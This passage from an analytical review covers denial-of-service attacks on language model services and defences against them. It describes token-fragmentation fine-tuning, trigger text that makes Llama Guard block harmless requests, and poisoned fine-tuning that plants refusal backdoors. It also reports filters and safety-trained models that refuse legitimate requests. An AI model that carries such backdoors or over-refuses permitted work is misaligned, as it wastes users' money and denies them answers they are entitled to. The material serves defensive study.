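inflation = tokens the model wrote ÷ tokens its tokenizer would normally use for the same text.

Cutting the training answers into the smallest possible pieces raised inflation on Llama 3.1 8B to 4.11 but lowered the model's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 82% to 72%, which a customer would probably notice. The final method, which keeps some common fragments whole, reached an inflation of 2.46 on the same model with 80% accuracy. Inflation ranged from 1.99 to 2.46 across the four models tested.

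The averages understate the harm done by the tampering. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by three to six percentage points on every model. One model's average rose because its score on science questions jumped from 51% to 71%. That gain is hard to attribute to the fragmentation itself, and the tampering may have changed how the model formats its answers.

On 50 everyday requests, the tampered Llama generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, while its visible text was 10% shorter. The tampering affects every request, so the attacker doesn't need to send any. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' poisoned model took 9.5 times as long when a request contained the trigger. If a tenth of requests contain it, the average time rises 1.9-fold.

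The company that hosts the model pays for the extra computation. But if an attack makes the same text take 2.5 times as many tokens and the company charges by the token, its customers pay 2.5 times as much for that text, and the company may even profit. Token limits also become stricter, because 1,024 tokens then hold only as much text as about 410 normally would.

Text-based checks are poor at detecting this attack. Five detectors together flagged 18% of the tampered model's exchanges and 22% of the original's. None of them runs the finished text through the tokenizer again to check whether the token count matches the number the model generated. The attack's own score uses this comparison, so a company that knows about fragmentation can easily check for it.

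### When the refusal is the attack

An attacker can also deny service by making a safety measure reject every request, which makes the model write less than usual. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with Llama Guard, a family of models from Meta that label conversations as safe or unsafe. They searched for a short text that would make the guard flag a harmless request. Their attacker inserts this text into the template that the victim's software wraps around every prompt, for instance by exploiting a bug in the software.

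An attacker with access to Llama Guard 3's internals could make it block more than 97% of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters of innocuous-looking text to the prompt. Without that access, an attacker could still get 85% to 87% blocked by placing the text at the start or end of the prompt. Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger falsely than the first. This may be because developers concentrate on the harmful requests a guard misses and pay less attention to false alarms.

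GPT-4o, which refuses requests itself rather than relying on a separate guard, declined fewer than 16% of harmless requests under the same kind of attack. The researchers suggest that it resists because it reasons before answering, but GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense. It may instead be easier to make a guard give the wrong one-word verdict than to make a model start writing a refusal in prose.

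They also fine-tuned OpenAI's models on 20 examples, some of which paired a trigger sentence with a refusal. GPT-3.5 then refused 78% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

The attacker needs access to the victim's software or training data, and someone with that access could often do more damage in other ways. But the damage from this attack is easy to miss if the operator measures throughput instead of goodput. Two existing defenses made the attack less effective, but they also left the guard catching fewer than 30% of truly harmful requests. An attacker can also slow down safety checkers that reason in text before giving a verdict, just like any other reasoning model.

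### What has happened on live services

A data leak led to the best-known restriction on requests for endless output. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, reports that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word, did so several hundred times and then diverged into other text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied directly from its training data. The researchers recovered a few megabytes of training data in all, including people's personal details, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

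404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a possible breach of OpenAI's rules. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* pointed out that the written rules contained no such ban. When journalists asked ChatGPT for the reason, it mentioned technical limitations, practicality and user experience. These answers are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't a statement by the company. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to stop the leak of training data and that any saving in computation was incidental.

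That saving could be large. *Bye Bye Bye* (2024) describes tests at the file-storage company Dropbox in which Breitenbach and Wood asked a version of GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever. The connection timed out after ten minutes, when the model had written more than 10,700 tokens. They estimate that filling the model's context window of about 32,000 tokens would have taken half an hour. By comparison, ChatGPT's refusal to repeat a word indefinitely takes about a dozen tokens.

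Breitenbach and Wood reported both problems to OpenAI in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed the leak of training data as a vulnerability and widened its filter on repetitive prompts within days. It also added a time limit on its servers and a message advising users to lower the output cap, but it did not confirm the ten-minute answers as a bug. It is unclear whether its servers had previously kept computing after the connection closed. If they had, OpenAI would have been paying for text that nobody could receive. These tests are good evidence that a very short request could once occupy a major commercial service for ten minutes, but they don't show that it slowed down anyone else's requests.

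The largest documented bills come from theft. In *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), Google describes criminals who steal a company's credentials and use its account to run language models. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports Google's finding that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and others a total of $1 million. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a case in which thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. In another case, a reseller charged its customers about $60 a month for unlimited access to advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs.

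The reseller's customers presumably want useful answers, and these accounts contain no evidence that anyone lengthened the answers on purpose. The victim still pays for every token, so longer answers raise the bill. An output cap limits the cost of each stolen call but not the number of calls, so Google's advice includes spending caps and quotas for each model.

None of these studies or field reports identifies a confirmed outage caused by induced long outputs, though one may still have happened. Providers seldom publish detailed causes of outages, and an overload caused by long outputs looks much like one caused by too many customers. Researchers can't easily settle the question by experiment, because a realistic test could take down a service other people are using.

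## Trials of defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is an output cap, which limits the cost of each answer but not the number of answers. At $40 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token cap limits each answer to 8 cents, but ten requests a minute that all reach the cap would still use 28.8 million tokens a day, worth $1,152. Agents have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that costs can build up across an agent's tool calls while the final output looks normal. A service therefore also needs a limit on each task or account.

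A low output cap interrupts legitimate work. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 99.7% of the answers in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were under 2,000 tokens, so a cap at that level would have cut off very few of them. But GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on BenchOverflow's everyday prompts, so the same cap would probably cut off a large share of its answers.

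### A reminder to be concise

Feiglin and colleagues tried adding a fixed sentence to each request, asking for a concise, precise answer. To measure the effect on normal use, they ran the benchmark's everyday prompts with and without that sentence. A language model judged whether each response answered the prompt fully, partially or not at all.

| Model | Mean tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
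| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 796 → 108 | 88.5% → 54.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 454 → 148 | 64.0% → 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 465 → 150 | 62.5% → 47.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 453 → 146 | 62.0% → 47.5% |

With the reminder, GPT-5 wrote 29% less with no loss of quality, though its one-point gain is only four answers out of 400. Gemini wrote 92% less, but about two-fifths of its fully correct answers became partial. At $40 per million tokens, the reminder would save $2.38 on 100 of Gemini's answers, or about 6 cents for each fully correct answer lost. The saving would be smaller on a cheaper model, and a follow-up question would use up part of it. The judge's scores may overstate the loss, though, since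 a 51-token answer can satisfy a user and still lack details needed for full marks.

On the oversized requests, the reminder worked best for roleplay, endless text and some of the layered lists. It worked least well on requests that stress the tokenizer, because a task such as writing out the numbers from 1 to 10,000 can't be done briefly. The Qwen models' answers became much shorter, while GPT-5 still wrote long ones. GPT-5 therefore got relatively little protection, though it also lost least on everyday prompts.

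The reminder also reduced continued refusals. Models still apologised but then kept the answer short. This impression comes from reading the answers without counting refusals, so it is unclear whether the models refused more often or only more briefly.

### RecurrentDetector: stopping a loop from the inside

A model's operator can monitor its internal state and stop an answer that has fallen into a loop. RecurrentDetector, built by Yu and colleagues, records which of the model's neurons are active at each token and compares that pattern with those of the other tokens in the same answer. The similarity of two tokens is the share of neurons that are in the same state, on or off, for both. A token's closest match is about 85% similar in normal text and above 95% in a loop. Once an answer reaches 400 tokens, as about 22% of ShareGPT answers do, a small neural network checks these similarities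 after every new token and stops the answer if they indicate a loop.

The researchers tested the detector on six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They used 2,200 harmless prompts and 1,200 that caused loops, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. On average, the detector caught 82.9% of loops and wrongly flagged 2.59% of normal answers. It caught every loop on Vicuna 7B and 98.6% on Llama 3 8B, but only 60% on Llama 2 7B and 50% on Llama 2 13B. Its accuracy on Llama 2 13B was still 95% because most of the test prompts were harmless, so accuracy is a poor guide to how many attacks the detector stops.

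Each check took 0.36 milliseconds, a small addition to the 14 to 25 milliseconds that GPT-4o takes to generate a token. The detector's main limitation is that it only recognises repetition, so it can't stop a long answer that doesn't repeat itself. It might also stop legitimate repetitive text, such as a long table with nearly identical rows, but the researchers didn't test this separately. All the looping prompts came from the team's own search program. Since loops that look identical can arise in different ways inside a model, the detector may do worse on loops with other causes.

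### PD3F: making heavy users wait

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a queue that favours well-behaved users with a flexible limit on answer length. After each request, the software compares its running time, processor use, memory use and length with those of past normal requests. A user whose requests look abnormal loses reputation and moves down the queue. Because the software takes these measurements after a request has run, it penalises the user's later requests but can't prevent the first long answer.

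Reputation also sets a soft cap on the length of each answer:

soft cap = minimum + (current reputation ÷ starting reputation) × (maximum − minimum),

where the minimum is twice the average answer length. If answers average 250 tokens and the maximum is 4,096, a user with half the starting reputation gets a soft cap of 2,298. Beyond that point, the software makes the end token more likely, especially if the text repeats itself, so the answer comes to an end instead of breaking off. In one set of runs on Llama 3.1 8B with a soft cap of 1,000, attacked answers stopped near 1,000 tokens instead of running to 4,096.

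Researchers tested the PD3F defence against three attacks on six open models: AutoDoS, the search attack by Geiping and colleagues, and the poisoned fine-tuning by Gao and colleagues. PD3F identified 98% to 100% of attack requests on average. In most tests, honest users completed more than four times as many requests per unit of time with PD3F as with a first-come, first-served queue, and more than twice as many as when users took turns.

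These gains are probably larger than a modern service would get. The test server handled one request at a time, a setting the researchers chose to make the defence as effective as possible. On such a server, a long answer delays every request behind it, whereas with continuous batching it takes up only one slot.

The false alarms are also hard to assess. Zhang and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flagged requests that were harmless. It averaged about 1% and reached 6.6% on Mistral 7B, but it depends on how many attacks the test includes. If there were as many attacks as normal requests, the Mistral figures would mean PD3F flagged 5% to 7% of normal requests. The normal requests were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment included no legitimate requests for long text, so it doesn't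 show how PD3F would treat a customer who regularly needs long reports.

The defence had little effect on speed when there was no attack, except on Llama 3.1 70B, where the same work took 7,916 seconds instead of 4,750. Average accuracy fell by four points on two of the three models and rose by ten on the third. The tests used only 100 questions from each of three sets, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

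### SHIELD: screening the prompt

Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, criticise PD3F because penalising one user does not stop another from sending the same prompt. They screen prompts instead. SHIELD first compares each prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks, then searches the prompt for exact fragments of those attacks. If neither check finds anything, a language model judges the prompt, with similar known attacks as examples. Any of the three stages can reject the prompt.

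If an attack gets through and causes a very long answer, a second program tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model to find the part responsible, then adds it to the database. If the attack is of a new type, a third program also rewrites the judge's instructions. SHIELD can improve after a failure without anyone retraining a model.

The table shows the F1 scores of two filters against four attacks on Llama 2. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that were attacks, and a perfect score is 100. The perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The other filter uses a language model to judge the prompt, without giving the model any examples.

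| Attack | Perplexity filter | Language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| Geiping and colleagues' search | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's clearest advantage was on AutoDoS, whose prompts are fluent English. On EOGen, the much simpler perplexity filter did slightly better, although the paper states that SHIELD consistently scores highest.

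An F1 score doesn't show whether a filter's errors are missed attacks or false alarms. SHIELD's score of 95.3 on EOGen could mean that it missed 9% of attacks and raised no false alarms, or that it caught every attack and 9% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Sivaroopan and colleagues set the first stage's threshold so that it flagged no harmless prompts in a validation set of 100. Even if all 100 were harmless, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

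False alarms at the later stages may be more common in real use. For AutoDoS, the program that rewrites the judge's instructions produced a rule that treats requests for many detailed answers as malicious. A teacher who wants a set of worked examples makes that kind of request, and SHIELD, rather than the model, would then refuse it. The harmless test prompts were unlikely to reveal this problem because they came from the same five collections of short tasks as PD3F's.

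The three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. The first stage can stop an attack that is already in the database, but a legitimate request has to pass all three, which delays the model's answer by 1.76 seconds. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, LoopLLM's attack made users of Qwen3 8B wait about as long.

### Most flagged requests would be legitimate

Attacks are much rarer in normal traffic than in these tests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 2.6% of legitimate requests, roughly RecurrentDetector's average. In a million requests,

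attacks flagged = 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

legitimate requests flagged = 0.026 × 999,000 = 25,974

share of flagged requests that are legitimate = 25,974 ÷ 26,964 ≈ 96%.

Catching more attacks hardly changes this. With RecurrentDetector's actual detection rate of 82.9%, the legitimate share of flagged requests is 97%. For half the flagged requests to be real attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, and demonstrating that would take about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. Checking fewer answers also helps. If the 2.6% false-alarm rate applied only to the 22% of answers that pass 400 tokens, the legitimate share would be 85%.

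The value of such a detector depends heavily on the cap. Stopping an attack at 400 tokens instead of 128,000 saves $5.10, so stopping 990 attacks saves about $5,050, or 19 cents for each legitimate request flagged. If the service has a cap of 4,096 tokens, the saving falls to about half a cent. Few operators would interrupt a customer to save that little, although these sums leave out delays to other users.

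If an attack makes one request in ten hostile, the share of flagged requests that are legitimate falls to 19%. An operator could therefore reserve the harsher measures for when the server is overloaded and rely on the cap otherwise.

### Reasoning budgets

Reasoning models need limits on hidden text as well. A reasoning budget limits the tokens a model can use before its answer. Developers can keep a model within this budget by rewarding short reasoning during training, stopping the reasoning once the model seems certain enough, or giving easy questions a smaller allowance. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found that most of this work aims to make normal use more efficient and deals with attacks only indirectly. It also describes dedicated defences against endless reasoning as scarce.

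Researchers have done a little testing against attackers. In the PD3F experiments, Zhang and colleagues tried two methods for controlling output length, and neither worked consistently. One, which guides the model's reasoning with planning tokens, countered AutoDoS 100% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B but only 40% on Qwen2.5 7B, and it never worked on the poisoned models. None of these were reasoning models, so the results are only weak evidence of how the methods would perform against attacks such as OverThink. Efficiency gains on ordinary questions don't establish that a method will work when someone is trying to prolong the reasoning.

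### Does shorter reasoning weaken refusals?

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared models before and after their reasoning was shortened, either by other researchers' methods or by one of their own. The table gives their results for Qwen3 8B on 400 harmful requests and a separate set of harmful agent tasks. L1 uses reinforcement learning to control the length of reasoning, TokenSkip removes tokens from it, and the preference training teaches the model to favour shorter answers of higher quality.

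| Version | Mean tokens on harmful requests | Safe answers | Harmful agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 682 | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| L1-Exact | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| L1-Max | 505 | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| Preference training | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| Told to be concise | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% |

L1 made the model clearly less safe, with about 40 more unsafe answers in 400. The drops of three or four points for TokenSkip and preference training could be due to chance. The judge, a version of Llama Guard, agreed with people on 90% of a sample of 513 labels.

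TokenSkip's outputs were as short as L1's but much safer, so the amount of shortening doesn't explain these results. On another 8B model, preference training cut the average output on harmful requests from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised the share of safe answers from 71.5% to 82.2%. Pruning QwQ-32B's reasoning halved the output but lowered the share of safe answers from 64.2% to 54.2%.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes: retraining may overwrite what the model learned about safety, or a shorter chain of reasoning may leave the model less room to notice harm. Overwriting seems more likely, since Ri and colleagues found that the decision to refuse rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. Researchers could test this by cutting the original model's reasoning to the length of L1's and comparing the two models.

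Zeng and colleagues tried the instruction to be concise on three models. It shortened all three models' answers to ordinary exam questions but lengthened their output on harmful requests. More frequent compliance can't fully explain the longer output, because two of the three models gave about as many safe answers as before. An operator who tests such an instruction only on normal requests would miss this increase.

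Training a model to refuse without reasoning takes even less compute, but it can make the model refuse too many harmless prompts. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3 0.6B trained this way refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes questions that only sound dangerous. That model is very small, and larger ones may refuse fewer.

### Who pays for a mistake

Each response to a suspected attack puts the cost of an error on someone different.

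| Response | If the request is legitimate | If it is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at the start | The user gets no answer | The provider pays only for screening |
| Shorten the answer | The user may get a less complete answer | The attack costs less but still costs something |
| Stop midway | The user has waited for an unfinished answer and may have to pay for it | The provider has already computed part of the answer |
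| Charge by use | The user pays for the length they wanted | The account holder pays, even if someone else caused the long answer |

Refusing at the start uses the least computation whether or not the request is an attack, so a provider that tries only to reduce its computing bill will tend to refuse too many requests. Stopping an answer midway wastes more computation, and a legitimate user may resend the request, which makes the provider compute the first part twice. Shortening answers requires no detector, but it affects every user, as the conciseness reminder did. PD3F's queue is milder because a user it wrongly penalises mainly waits longer, though a lower soft cap may also shorten that user's answers.

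Charging by use needs no detector either, and it works well when the person who asks for a long answer also pays for it. But it doesn't free the server for other users, and it charges the victim when an attacker forces a long answer through a decoy in a web page, a tampered tool or a stolen password.
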